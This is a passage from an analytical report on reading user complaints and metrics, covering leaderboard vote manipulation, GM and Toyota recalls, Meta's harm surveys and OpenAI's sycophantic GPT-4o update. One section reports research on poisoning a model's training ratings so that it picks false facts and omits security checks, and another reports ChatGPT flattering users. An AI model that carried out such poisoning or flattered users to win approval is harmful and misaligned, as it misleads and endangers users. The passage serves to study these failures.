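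Defences make manipulation harder but don't rule it out. Huang, Nasr and colleagues, in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with Chatbot Arena's developers. The developers already limited how fast people could vote and looked for bots and malicious users, and they were adding logins and further tests that a voter is human. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results, but their better manipulation methods still raised a model six or seven places. This filter can also discard honest votes, because an honest voter sometimes prefers the weaker model.

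Operators can also change how they count votes. Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving equal weight to different kinds of question, so that one kind can't dominate the ranking just because it is asked more often. They tested a different formula, which gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. With this formula, the largest gain from adding extra models to the ranking fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly.

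### Malicious ratings in training data

False ratings can do more damage if a developer trains on them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small open models by mixing malicious thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with ordinary feedback. In the main tests, 200 of 2,000 training examples were malicious. Given two statements to choose from, the model picked a false one about an invented animal as much as 65% of the time, up from 5%. When asked to write code, it left out an important security check in 60% of its answers. Its scores on a standard test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who relied on that test would not have noticed the damage.

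Adding more honest feedback did not weaken the effect much. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no malicious examples.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 examples, it did not repeat the false facts, even when 40% of the examples were malicious. After training on 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, it repeated them in 16% of answers. No company with ordinary safeguards should let half of its training ratings come from an attacker. Insecure code was the exception, perhaps because the model could already write it and needed little further training to do so.

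*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker may need a large set of false preferences to mislead a model. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, studied a defence that gives less weight to uncertain comparisons. If an attacker reverses at most C ratings over K rounds of training, Ni and Lai's upper limit on the total damage grows in proportion to C but not with K. The limit on damage per round therefore shrinks as honest ratings accumulate. Their proof assumes a much simpler system than a chatbot, and Hillel and colleagues' results suggest that real models may be more vulnerable to false ratings.

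Before training on the ratings, developers can also limit how much any one account contributes and read a sample of the conversations behind the ratings. They can then test the new model on the subjects that attracted an unusual number of ratings.

### When suspicion is the mistake

An analyst who expects manipulation may throw out true complaints. Among the #keep4o posts that made a demand, 13% objected to how others portrayed the campaigners, for example as deluded or as fake accounts. Yet Wu notes that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed one of the campaign's grievances, that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. An analyst who filtered out the hashtag as spam would have lost many accurate reports of this.

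In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become forgetful and careless. Some accused Anthropic of weakening it to save computing power. *Mystery solved*, a weak source because it is unsigned, reports that the company at first rejected this accusation. Anthropic later confirmed three faults. According to LeadDev, one was a bug that made the assistant repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, and another was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between steps, which made its code worse. Anthropic gave its explanation about seven weeks after the first fault.

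According to Anthropic, the users were right that quality had fallen but wrong about the motive. A company can truthfully deny an alleged motive while the fault continues, and anyone who thinks the company has also denied the fault will conclude that the users imagined the decline.

Complaints about intermittent faults are especially easy to dismiss. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) describes a bug that affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 for a month. Most users would have noticed nothing and could honestly have told the others they were imagining it. But complaints that a model has got worse aren't always right. In 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and The Decoder reports that OpenAI denied making significant changes. People who make this complaint usually compare today's answer with their memory of an older one, which nobody else can check.

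### Checking a complaint

A transcript lets an analyst examine the answer itself, though a user can edit it before sending it. The developer can check the transcript against its own records, but an outsider usually can't. Those records should also show the time, the model version and any switch between models. They can be wrong too, as Belt discovered, so it helps to have a second record from a different system.

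Reproducing the fault is often more convincing, but one failed attempt is weak evidence against a complaint. If a fault occurs in 1% of requests, ten attempts would miss it 90% of the time, and by the rule of three an analyst would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The attempts must also run on the system the user had. A bug in one group of servers won't appear on a test machine, and the developer may have changed the model since.

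Users can sometimes provide evidence that others can check. After Anthropic announced its fixes to Claude Code, a Reddit user checked the assistant's standing instructions and found that the ones about brevity were still there, according to InfoQ (2026). Anyone with the same version could repeat that check, so it didn't matter who the user was or what they thought of Anthropic.

Several independent reports are stronger evidence than one. If each of three people has a 20% chance of being mistaken about a fault, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%. If two of them repeated what the first said, that chance is still 20%. Analysts should therefore count people instead of posts, and find out whether the reporters had read one another's accounts, since similar wording alone is not enough to tell.

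People who have never heard of one another can make the same mistake. The Tesla owners crashed in different places on different days, and most of them probably had no contact with Sparks or with each other. But pressing the wrong pedal would have misled each of them in the same way, so their chances of being wrong can't simply be multiplied together. NHTSA could determine which pedal they pressed only from a record of the pedal's position.

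## What did owners' complaints show before the GM and Toyota recalls?

From 2003, some owners of General Motors (GM) cars accurately described a fault that turned out to be deadly, but GM did not recall the cars until 2014. Many Toyota owners described frightening bursts of acceleration, and the public came to suspect the cars' electronics. Government engineers found no electronic cause, though the cars did have two mechanical defects.

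### How the GM switch failed

In the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several related models, the ignition key turned too easily. A bump in the road or a driver's knee against the key ring could turn the key from "run" to "accessory", which powers the radio but not the engine. The engine then stopped, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to find out why the recall took so long, told the US Senate that a single engineer had approved a switch far below GM's own specification (*Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, 2014).

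Turning the key to the accessory position also cut power to the airbags. Many other advanced airbag systems apparently did not work this way, according to Foley & Lardner, a law firm that summarised the regulator's later review. A knock to the key could therefore both make a crash more likely and disable the airbags.

GM's engineers knew about the stalls by 2004. That year, a Cobalt's engine cut out on GM's test track after the driver's knee brushed against the key fob, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). A GM chronology published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) lists an internal report from October 2004 about keys turning while the car was moving. GM closed the report without action because the part supposedly met requirements.

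According to Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014), GM warned its dealers, but not its customers, in February 2005 that the switch could cause a stall. It told dealers to advise drivers to take unnecessary items off their key rings. The following month, engineers presented two "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself.

GM staff generally thought that a driver could still steer to the side of the road after the engine stopped, according to a passage of the report quoted by the Center for Auto Safety (2014). They therefore treated the stalls as a matter of "customer convenience" (quoted in GM Authority, 2014). Because of this label, GM's committees debated whether any fix was worth its cost. The engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not know that the airbags would fail too.

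### What owners reported

Some owners saw the danger at once. In June 2005, one sent NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, a copy of her letter to GM. Her Cobalt had switched off three times while she was driving, and a service manager had reproduced the problem by hitting her keychain with his knee. She called the fault "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one."

*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that NHTSA had received 9,266 complaints about the recalled GM models between January 2003 and the first recall in February 2014. This total includes complaints on every subject, so fewer were about the switch. Seventy-two of the complaints mentioned an injury and three mentioned a death. Manufacturers must also tell NHTSA about claims of death or injury, and about 90 of GM's reports on the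 same models involved at least one death. These deaths had various causes, but an analyst who read only owners' complaints would have missed nearly all of them.

Complaints about the switch also came in two forms that seemed unrelated. Some owners reported that the engine had cut out, and had no reason to mention airbags they hadn't needed. Others reported airbags that had not inflated in a crash, and might not have known the key's position. A reader had to know how the airbags got their power to see that both groups might be describing the same fault.

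The categories used for filing made the connection harder to find. The audit gives these examples:

| What the report described | Who chose the category | Category |
|---|---|---|
| An Ion's engine shut off when the driver's knee hit the keys | NHTSA's contractors | "Unknown or Other" and headlight switch |
| A Cobalt stalled on a highway when a GM employee's knee hit the key holder | GM | Engine and engine cooling |
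| A Pontiac Solstice switched off several times when a GM employee's knee hit the key ring | GM | Electrical |
| A bulletin for dealers about keys turning by accident | GM | Steering |
| A fatal Cobalt crash in which police suspected the ignition switch | GM | None of the listed systems |

An analyst who counted reports under any one of these headings would have found only one of the five. GM had 24 categories for a vehicle that might have 15,000 components. Owners who complained online had to choose from 18 parts, and the NHTSA employee who was the first to read the complaints estimated that 50% to 75% named the wrong part.

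In 2014, that employee also had only about 44 seconds for each complaint, assuming an eight-hour day. NHTSA received nearly 78,000 complaints that year, or about 330 each working day, and the employee spent roughly half the day on other duties. Engine problems got lower priority, so reports of stalls started at a disadvantage.

About 10% of complaints normally went to specialists for a closer look. For the models that GM later recalled, the share was only 3%, or 27 of the 926 complaints received between a 2013 change in record-keeping and the recall. Eleven of the 27 alleged that the front airbags had failed. The specialists pursued none of the 11, noting either that there was no trend to act on or that the hazard was minimal.

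### Why NHTSA did not investigate in 2007

A Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash made the connection that NHTSA had missed. The trooper found that the ignition had apparently been in the accessory position, then searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about 2005 Cobalts switching off on the road. Three mentioned a knee or leg touching the key or key chain. The trooper's February 2007 report concluded that the key had probably turned and prevented the airbags from inflating. Five complaints were enough to support this conclusion because the trooper had a specific crash to explain and knew what to search for.

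NHTSA had the report by June 2007. Two of its staff reviewed the file, but neither recorded the trooper's explanation. One of them, an airbag investigator, noticed that the car had been in accessory mode but blamed the airbag failure on the long delay between the first and last impacts.

In April testimony to Congress, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, Friedman (2014), then NHTSA's acting head, said accessory mode had not alarmed the agency's staff because they believed airbags stayed ready to fire for up to 60 seconds after a loss of power. GM's service literature supported this belief.

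NHTSA's analysts had meanwhile found 43 incidents in which a Cobalt's airbags might have failed. In September 2007, a staff member proposed investigating the Cobalt and Ion, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. In November, a panel declined the proposal without recording why. Staff later told the inspector general that the panel thought the airbags had not inflated because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. Advanced airbags are designed not to inflate when they could do more harm than good, which may be the case when an unbelted person is thrown forward.

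The airbag investigator also argued against opening a case because the rate of complaints about failed airbags was similar to that of comparable cars. This comparison is sensible, but it can easily miss a rare defect. Suppose a model would normally get 20 airbag complaints, and a defect adds four. Even without the defect, chance would produce 24 or more complaints about one time in five.

It would have been far more informative to compare models only on crashes in which the ignition was in the accessory position and the airbags did not inflate. Few cars of any make should crash this way, so even a handful of such crashes in one model would stand out. NHTSA's crash investigators had found this combination in both Cobalt crashes they had examined by 2007, and they found it in a third in 2009.

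Despite the 2007 decision, NHTSA's head of enforcement, who had not attended the panel, wanted staff to learn as much as they could quickly because people had died. The employee assigned to monitor the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over.

New complaints led a colleague to reconsider the proposal in 2010. The colleague dropped it because the rate of injury crashes with failed airbags had fallen by nearly half for Cobalts from 2005 and 2006. But GM had not recalled those cars to replace their switches, so the fall could have meant that owners of ageing cars were less likely to complain.

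A year later, NHTSA compared 22 models with possible airbag problems. The Cobalt ranked only 15th for owners' complaints, but fourth for deaths and second for injuries in the reports that manufacturers had to file.

### The delay at GM and the count of deaths

GM made the fault harder to trace by changing the part without changing its number. In 2006, the engineer who had approved the original switch authorised a stiffer one under the old part number. According to Valukas, investigators then spent years wondering why crash data differed so much between Cobalts made before and after the 2008 model year, even though the switches were supposedly identical. The engineer later told GM's safety staff that he had never changed the switch. In 2013, an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took old and new switches apart and showed that they differed. GM waited another ten months before starting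 the recall.

Neither GM nor NHTSA disputed the delay or its seriousness, but it was less clear how much of it was NHTSA's fault. Friedman told Congress that GM had held back critical information. According to PBS (2014), a report by the Republican majority on a House committee concluded that NHTSA should have found the fault seven years before the recall. NHTSA accepted some blame in a later review. According to Automotive Fleet, the review found that GM had given scant answers to questions about failed airbags and invoked legal privilege, and that NHTSA had not pressed for more. In 2015, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that GM had admitted failing to disclose the defect to NHTSA and misleading consumers.

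The death count depends on who was counting and why. GM at first linked 13 deaths to the switch and had acknowledged 15 by September 2015. Its compensation fund received 473 death claims and approved 124, according to Just Auto.

The fund wanted to pay families quickly, so its lawyers did no technical evaluations and ignored driver negligence. Autoblog (2015) reports that 61% of the approved claims, which covered injuries as well as deaths, involved another possible factor, such as drink-driving or not wearing a seat belt. Some of the 124 people might have died even if the switch had worked, and some families may never have filed a claim. The fund's figure is better evidence that GM's first count was too low than of the exact number of deaths.

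### Toyota and the search for an electronic fault

For years, NHTSA had also received complaints that Toyotas accelerated without the driver's command. In August 2009, a Lexus, one of Toyota's brands, sped out of control near San Diego and killed an off-duty highway patrol officer and three members of his family. A passenger had phoned the emergency services to say that the accelerator was stuck. Toyota recalled millions of cars over the next few months, Congress held hearings, and complaints rose steeply. The publicity made notoriety bias likely, and some of the new complaints described crashes from earlier years, so the rise could not simply mean that the cars had become more dangerous.

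The recalls addressed two mechanical defects. A floor mat could trap the accelerator pedal, as happened in the Lexus, which had a mat made for a different model. Some pedals could stick partway down or return too slowly when released.

Many complaints seemed to fit neither defect, and some people suspected the electronic throttle. In these cars, the accelerator pedal sends a signal to a computer, which decides how far to open the throttle. A software error might open the throttle and leave no trace for a mechanic to find. At Congress's request, NHTSA asked NASA engineers to look for such an error.

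NASA's engineers studied more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code and tested the electronics, including their response to electromagnetic interference. In February 2011, NHTSA and NASA reported that they had found no electronic fault that could cause dangerous acceleration at high speed. NASA added that this did not prove that no such fault existed, because no practical amount of testing could rule out every error in such a complex system.

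NHTSA also read the event data recorders from 58 crashed Toyotas. These devices store a few seconds of data on speed and pedal use. In more than half of the cars, the recorder showed no braking, which suggests that drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. At least one crash was consistent with a trapped pedal. NHTSA later reached a similar conclusion about pedal errors when it rejected an investor's petition about Teslas.

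The recorders were strong evidence against the idea that the brakes had failed to stop a runaway engine in most of these crashes. They were weaker evidence about the software, because a recorder depends on signals from the car's own electronics.

The dispute over the software continued in court, where an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable in October 2013 for a 2007 crash that injured Jean Bookout, the driver of a Camry, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, had examined Toyota's code. He testified that a memory error could stop the task that controlled the throttle and leave the throttle open. He also argued that the system's safety checks might not detect the failure.

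The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before jurors could add punitive damages. The verdict is compatible with the recorder data. The jury only had to decide which explanation of one crash was more likely, and a rare software fault could exist even if most of the drivers who complained had pressed the wrong pedal. Barr's testimony described a possible mechanism but didn't estimate how often it caused crashes.

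Toyota's electronics were not to blame, but the company had misled the public about the floor mats and sticking pedals. It admitted this in March 2014, when it agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation. Toyota had assured customers that its first recall dealt with the cause of the problem, although it knew about the sticking pedals and knew that floor mats could trap the pedals in other models.

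### Separating the symptom from the cause

Owners in both cases accurately reported what they could feel. The GM engines did stop, and the Toyotas did surge. Owners were less reliable about causes they could not see, such as which pedal they were pressing. GM's staff wrongly rejected the owners' view of how serious the stopping was, while many people in the Toyota case accepted an explanation for the surging along with the reports of it.

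Counting complaints under one heading was misleading in both cases. GM and NHTSA split complaints about a single fault among categories for engines, steering and headlights. In Toyota's case, the label "unintended acceleration" covered trapped pedals, sticking pedals and drivers' mistakes, which needed different remedies.

Comparing Toyota with other makes would also have been unreliable, but for a different reason than with GM. After months of news about runaway Toyotas, a higher complaint rate than Ford's would have reflected the publicity as well as any difference between the cars.

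NHTSA has since changed how it looks for defects. It told the inspector general that staff would check whether a symptom in one part of a car might point to a critical failure in another, a check that would have connected stalls in GM cars to the airbags.

### What carries over to AI products

An AI company can repeat GM's classification mistake if its feedback menu has no option for reporting harm. It can also do so if users complain that an assistant agrees with everything and support staff file the complaints under "tone" or "personality", as if they were a matter of taste. The staff who read complaints and the staff who know how flattery can harm users therefore need to see the same reports.

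Searching backwards from a serious incident should also work for AI. A developer that learns of a user's breakdown could look for earlier, milder complaints about the same behaviour, as the Wisconsin trooper looked for complaints about stalls. This takes far fewer reports than waiting until a product has drawn more complaints than its rival.

Patterns in complaints are easier to find for cars than for AI because a given car model changes slowly. A 2005 Cobalt with its original switch had the same fault in 2013, so eight years of complaints could all be about one part. An AI developer may replace a model within months, before enough people have complained to reveal a pattern. GM created a similar problem when it changed the switch without changing the part number, so investigators compared two different parts that they believed were identical. AI developers can avoid that confusion by attaching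 the exact model version and its instructions to every report.

Car makers can also usually find the people at risk. US law requires them to notify the owners of recalled cars, and NHTSA can divide complaints by the number of cars made. A chatbot's developer can write to its account holders, but it may have no way to reach people who use its model through another company's product or who downloaded a copy. But it can repair a model on its own servers for everyone at once, whereas GM had no replacement parts ready when it announced its recall, and Friedman expected the repairs to take several months.

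Physical evidence is the hardest part of a car investigation to replace when the complaint is about a chatbot. A chatbot transcript can cover weeks of conversation, while a crash recorder covers a few seconds, and an investigator can retest the same model if the developer has kept it. But the transcript may not show what the user did after closing the chat.

Outsiders' access to the product is a bigger difference. The plaintiff's expert could examine GM's switches without relying on GM's account of them, because the parts were in cars that people owned. When a developer withdraws a model that ran only on its own servers, outsiders have nothing comparable to examine.

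## What did social media companies learn from engagement figures and from their own research on harm?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, records what its users click, and its staff have also asked users about bad experiences. Leaked documents and court exhibits let outsiders compare what the two methods found.

### Facebook's 2018 change to its feed

In late 2017, people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less than before. According to Metz of CNN Business, Facebook responded with a new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which it began using in early 2018 to rank the posts in each person's feed. MSI gave points for implicit signals, including replies to event invitations, and took into account the relationship between the people involved.

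Facebook changed the points often. The table gives some of the values, mostly from *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. The early value for emoji reactions comes from Nieman Lab (2021).

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as love or anger | 5 at first, 0 to 2 by September 2020 |
| Reshare | 5 in January 2018 |
| Text comment | 15 to 30 in January 2018 |

An angry comment could earn a post as many points as an approving one. Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the effects in 2018. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reports that his example was a BuzzFeed list of things white people say, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed or argued about race. At the January 2018 values, those shares and comments would be worth at least 305,000 points, the same as 305,000 likes, before any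 adjustment for relationships.

BuzzFeed had a financial reason to complain, since it made its money from viral posts, but Facebook's researchers had similar concerns. One internal memo, quoted by the publishers' group News Media Alliance, warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts. According to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, researchers reported in 2019 that political parties in the EU, Taiwan and India had told them the change forced the parties to be more negative on Facebook. If the parties were right, MSI affected what people posted as well as which posts others saw.

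Facebook accepted some of the proposed remedies. It eventually cut the value of an angry reaction to zero, and *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds* reports that engagement did not suffer. Staff also proposed removing the boost for posts that Facebook expected to spread through long chains of reshares. According to the Journal, Facebook removed it for civic and health topics in spring 2020, but Zuckerberg, its chief executive, did not want to extend the change to other topics if that would materially reduce MSI.

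Facebook defended the 2018 change as a way to improve people's experience by favouring posts that start conversations (see Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that ranking changes were not to blame for divisions that had been growing for decades. That is a fair reply to the claim that Facebook created the divisions, but it doesn't address the researchers' narrower point that the ranking rewarded posts people fought over. Training a chatbot on approval can reward flattery in much the same way.

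### Reports, prevalence and a survey

Meta has had at least three ways to count harm on its platforms.

| | User reports | Prevalence | Survey of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Meta counts | Messages that users submit | Views of posts that break its rules | People who had a given experience in the past week |
| Who decides that something was bad | The user, then Meta | Meta's reviewers | The user |

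Meta defines "prevalence" as the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. It estimates this by sampling views and checking the posts against its rules. Unlike a count of reports, the estimate doesn't depend on whether anyone complains or how hard the reporting form is to use. The difficulty of using that form was the subject of Meta's dispute with the EU.

Instagram's well-being team created the survey with Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who consulted for Instagram from 2019 to 2021, and called it the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). The design appears in slides by Instagram (2024), which became a court exhibit. In the summer of 2021, Instagram asked a random sample of users about 22 possible problems, including bullying, unwanted sexual advances, app crashes and too many advertisements. Each person received questions about five of them,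 chosen at random, and could answer "yes, during the last 7 days", "yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "no".

Staff who ran an older Meta survey with the same three answers included the middle one because people who are asked only about the past week may also report things that happened earlier.

People who had experienced any of the five problems got further questions about one of them, such as how often it had happened, what they felt and what they did about it.

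| Age | At least one of the five problems in the past week |
|---|---|
| 13–15 | 54.1% |
| 16–17 | 57.3% |
| 18–21 | 55.7% |
| 45 and over | 31.2% |
| All respondents | 51.6% |

A person who had seen too many advertisements counts the same in these totals as one who had been threatened, so the totals are not rates of harm. They also understate how many people had at least one of the 22 problems, because nobody answered questions about more than five.

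The figures for particular problems are more useful. Béjar emailed some of them to Zuckerberg in October 2021 and later released the email with notes (Béjar (2023), in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*). According to the notes, the age figures in the email were too high because they were percentages of the 13- to 15-year-olds who had reported some bad experience, not of everyone that age. Multiplying them by 54.1% gives a rough correction.

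| Experience of 13- to 15-year-olds in the past week | In the email | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 39.4% | 21% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | 13% |
| Were the target of bullying | 21.8% | 12% |

The first two corrected figures match those in The Wall Street Journal's *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), which also reports that 26% of users under 16 had witnessed hostility over someone's race, religion or identity. Girls aged 13 to 15 were nearly twice as likely as boys to have felt worse about themselves (27.4% and 14.6%), while boys were more likely to have been bullied (14.4% and 8.6%).

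More results came out in February 2026 with the testimony of Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. Nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images, according to Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026). About 8% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to, according to Shepparton News.

### Why the three figures differ

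Béjar told Zuckerberg that 51% of Instagram users had had a bad or harmful experience in the past week, that 1% of those people had reported it, and that 2% of the reports had led Instagram to remove something. For every 10,000 users, that is 5,100 people with a bad experience, 51 reports and about one removal.

The 1% is not a good estimate of how often people report serious harm, because the 5,100 experiences included problems such as app crashes, which few people would report as a bad post. If half of the experiences were of that kind, the reporting rate for the rest would be about 2%. People also responded in other ways, most commonly by blocking or muting the account, followed by closing Instagram.

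Meta's prevalence figures look tiny beside the survey's. For the third quarter of 2021, Meta put bullying and harassment at five to six views in every 10,000 on Instagram. But a small share of views can reach a large share of people. If p is the share of views that show bullying and a person sees V posts in a week, the chance of seeing at least one such post is

1 − (1 − p)^V

If p is 0.00055, a person who sees 30 posts a day has an 11% chance of seeing bullying within a week, and one who sees 100 posts a day has a 32% chance. In the survey, 10.6% of people aged 45 and over had witnessed bullying in the past week, compared with 31.1% of those aged 22 to 26. The close match is partly luck, because the post counts are invented and the formula assumes that bullying is spread evenly among users. But the calculation does show that 0.055% and 31% can both be accurate.

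Prevalence estimates and the survey also define harm differently. When Béjar's 16-year-old daughter posted about cars on Instagram, someone commented "Get back to the kitchen". The comment deeply upset her, but it was far from breaking Instagram's rules. In a prevalence estimate it would count as harmless, and reporting it would probably have achieved nothing. In the survey, she could have said that someone had insulted her.

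A sample of posts also can't capture harm that happens in private messages. Among people who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said it had happened there.

Meta's staff knew that the company's rules didn't match users' experiences. According to Béjar's notes, a 2018 Facebook study found that people rated borderline content just as harmful as content that broke the rules. Béjar asked Zuckerberg to find out how much of what upset people broke the rules, since removing more rule-breaking posts would do little about the rest.

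### Objections to the survey

Mosseri said in his testimony that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic". People may, for example, report things they merely dislike. The 51.6% total may include such reports, and advertisements were the leading complaint when Instagram multiplied the number of people who had each problem by how often it happened.

An independent survey suggests that reported rates of negative experiences depend heavily on the survey question. *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* describes a panel whose members were asked whether they had witnessed or experienced something that affected them negatively in the past 28 days. The rate was highest on X, at just over one user in five, so Instagram's was lower. In the BEEF survey, which used a much broader list of experiences, Instagram's rate was 51.6% in one week. The comparison is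 rough because the surveys covered different people and years.

The objection is weaker for the individual questions. A 14-year-old who says she received unwanted sexual advances is reporting something that happened to her, not a matter of taste. Stone pointed out that Instagram had not precisely defined such advances, so the 13% probably covers everything from a clumsy compliment to a criminal approach. The finding would still be serious even if only a quarter of the cases were grave. Reports of feeling worse after seeing other people's posts are harder to interpret, because the feeling can be real even when nobody has done anything wrong and there is no post Instagram should remove.

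The slides were also not peer-reviewed. The researcher was still adding results to them, and a third of respondents dropped out before giving their age. Outside reviewers might have caught mistakes like the inflated figures in Béjar's email. But the sample was random, the questions were specific, and the researcher compared groups with standard statistical tests. Meta also had no obvious reason to exaggerate harm in slides meant for its own staff.

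Stone denied that Meta had rejected the survey approach and said the company acts on both surveys and prevalence figures. If so, Meta trusts such surveys enough to let them guide its own decisions, which makes their results harder to dismiss when outsiders cite them.

### What the court cases added

Juries in several 2026 trials saw Meta's internal research. In New Mexico, the state argued that Meta's public assurances about teenagers' safety contradicted research it had largely kept secret, according to MLex, a legal news service. On 24 March, the jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its services (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The jury set a penalty of $375 million, which Newsday reported was less than a fifth of what prosecutors wanted. In August, a judge added $567 million and ordered new safeguards,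 including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Meta said it would appeal.

A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and partly to blame for the depression and anxiety of a woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $6 million, with Meta to pay 70%. According to Daily Journal's *Instagram chief pressed on growth versus teen safety at trial* (2026), jurors had seen internal emails warning that lifting restrictions on cosmetic filters could put growth ahead of teenagers' safety. The judge let the verdict stand, and Meta appealed in July.

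The Los Angeles jury decided what had happened to one person, and the New Mexico jury decided whether Meta had broken a consumer protection law. Neither verdict establishes how common any harm is. A jury can reasonably find that a company misled the public without accepting every percentage in the company's slides.

The claims in a federal trial in Oakland remain allegations because Meta settled with 47 states for $17 billion before the jury could decide (Ortutay, 2026). Béjar told the jury that Instagram's attitude to users under 13 was "Don't ask, don't tell". The states also produced a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were removing important information about teenagers' safety from material for Mosseri and other executives, to reduce the risk of lawsuits (MLex, 2026). Mosseri said this was news to him (Bell, 2026).

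New Mexico won a separate case about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. In October, a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over 26 deceptive statements, and found that Facebook had kept making promises after its employees warned that it couldn't keep them (Hendricks, 2026, in *'No corporation is too powerful'*). Meta argued that the state had never shown that any New Mexican had relied on the statements or suffered harm from them.

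### Internal experiments

An experiment can show whether a platform caused the harm, which surveys and reports can't. In a 2020 project called Mercury, Meta and the research company Nielsen studied people who stopped using Facebook for a week, according to court filings that Reuters described in November 2025. Those people reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta buried the result. Meta said it had stopped the project because the method was flawed. That objection has some force, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so and may expect to feel better, but a better experiment could have tested for that effect.

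The BEEF survey also included an experiment. Instagram had withheld its safety and well-being teams' recent changes from a random group of users, and surveyed both this group and people with the normal app. People with the normal app were less likely to report disturbing violence or trouble posting, and more likely to worry about data privacy. The slides mention no other significant differences. Six months of work had therefore made little measurable difference to most of the problems Instagram compared, though the survey could not reliably detect changes smaller than one percentage point.

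### When the growth measure and the harm measure disagree

That limit matters when a company has to choose between growth and safety. Meta can measure engagement every day from the records of all its users, so it can detect even a tiny change. Suppose a new feature raises engagement by 0.2% but also raises the share of teenagers who get unwanted sexual advances each week from 13.0% to 13.5%. Among 10 million teenagers, that increase in harm would affect 50,000 more each week. Meta would easily detect the rise in engagement, but a survey like BEEF would probably miss the rise in harm. If managers require clear evidence of both, they will usually choose growth.

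Staff incentives can have the same effect. Béjar and his colleagues asked Instagram to set formal goals for reducing bad experiences as users defined them, and he says the company did not adopt all their recommendations. According to the Journal, managers who had built their careers on lowering prevalence were unreceptive to the idea that this approach wasn't working. Those managers could meet their targets even if users' experience stayed the same. If the Oakland allegation is true, executives also saw full figures on growth but incomplete ones on harm.

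Growth and safety don't always conflict. Facebook lost no engagement when it stopped rewarding anger. Bad experiences also hurt the company, since every problem in the BEEF survey discouraged some people from posting. Contact from a fake account had the least effect, but 22.6% of those affected still said it had stopped them from posting or discouraged them at least somewhat. A company that tracks engagement only over a few weeks could easily miss such a slow loss.

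Meta would probably lose users if it made some changes, at least if it acted alone. The New Mexico judge left autoplay and endless scrolling in place, although critics consider them among the most harmful features. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he did so because rival platforms use the same features, so restricting only Meta's would put it at a disadvantage.

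## How have AI developers weighed user data against structured evaluation?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that trial users liked but some of its own testers distrusted. It withdrew the update within days because ChatGPT had begun to flatter people. The decision is unusually well documented publicly, because OpenAI published two explanations and The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

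### The evidence before the GPT-4o launch

OpenAI trains each update with several rewards, including ones for correct, helpful, safe or popular answers. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Experiments with simulated users had shown the year before that training on such clicks can go badly wrong. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory and how current its information was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

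OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. According to the Times investigation, which Khaleej Times republished, a candidate called HH stood out when the company tried them on some of its users. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day.

OpenAI then sent HH to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off. It did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language.

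When OpenAI made its decision, it had four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Result | Could it have revealed sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
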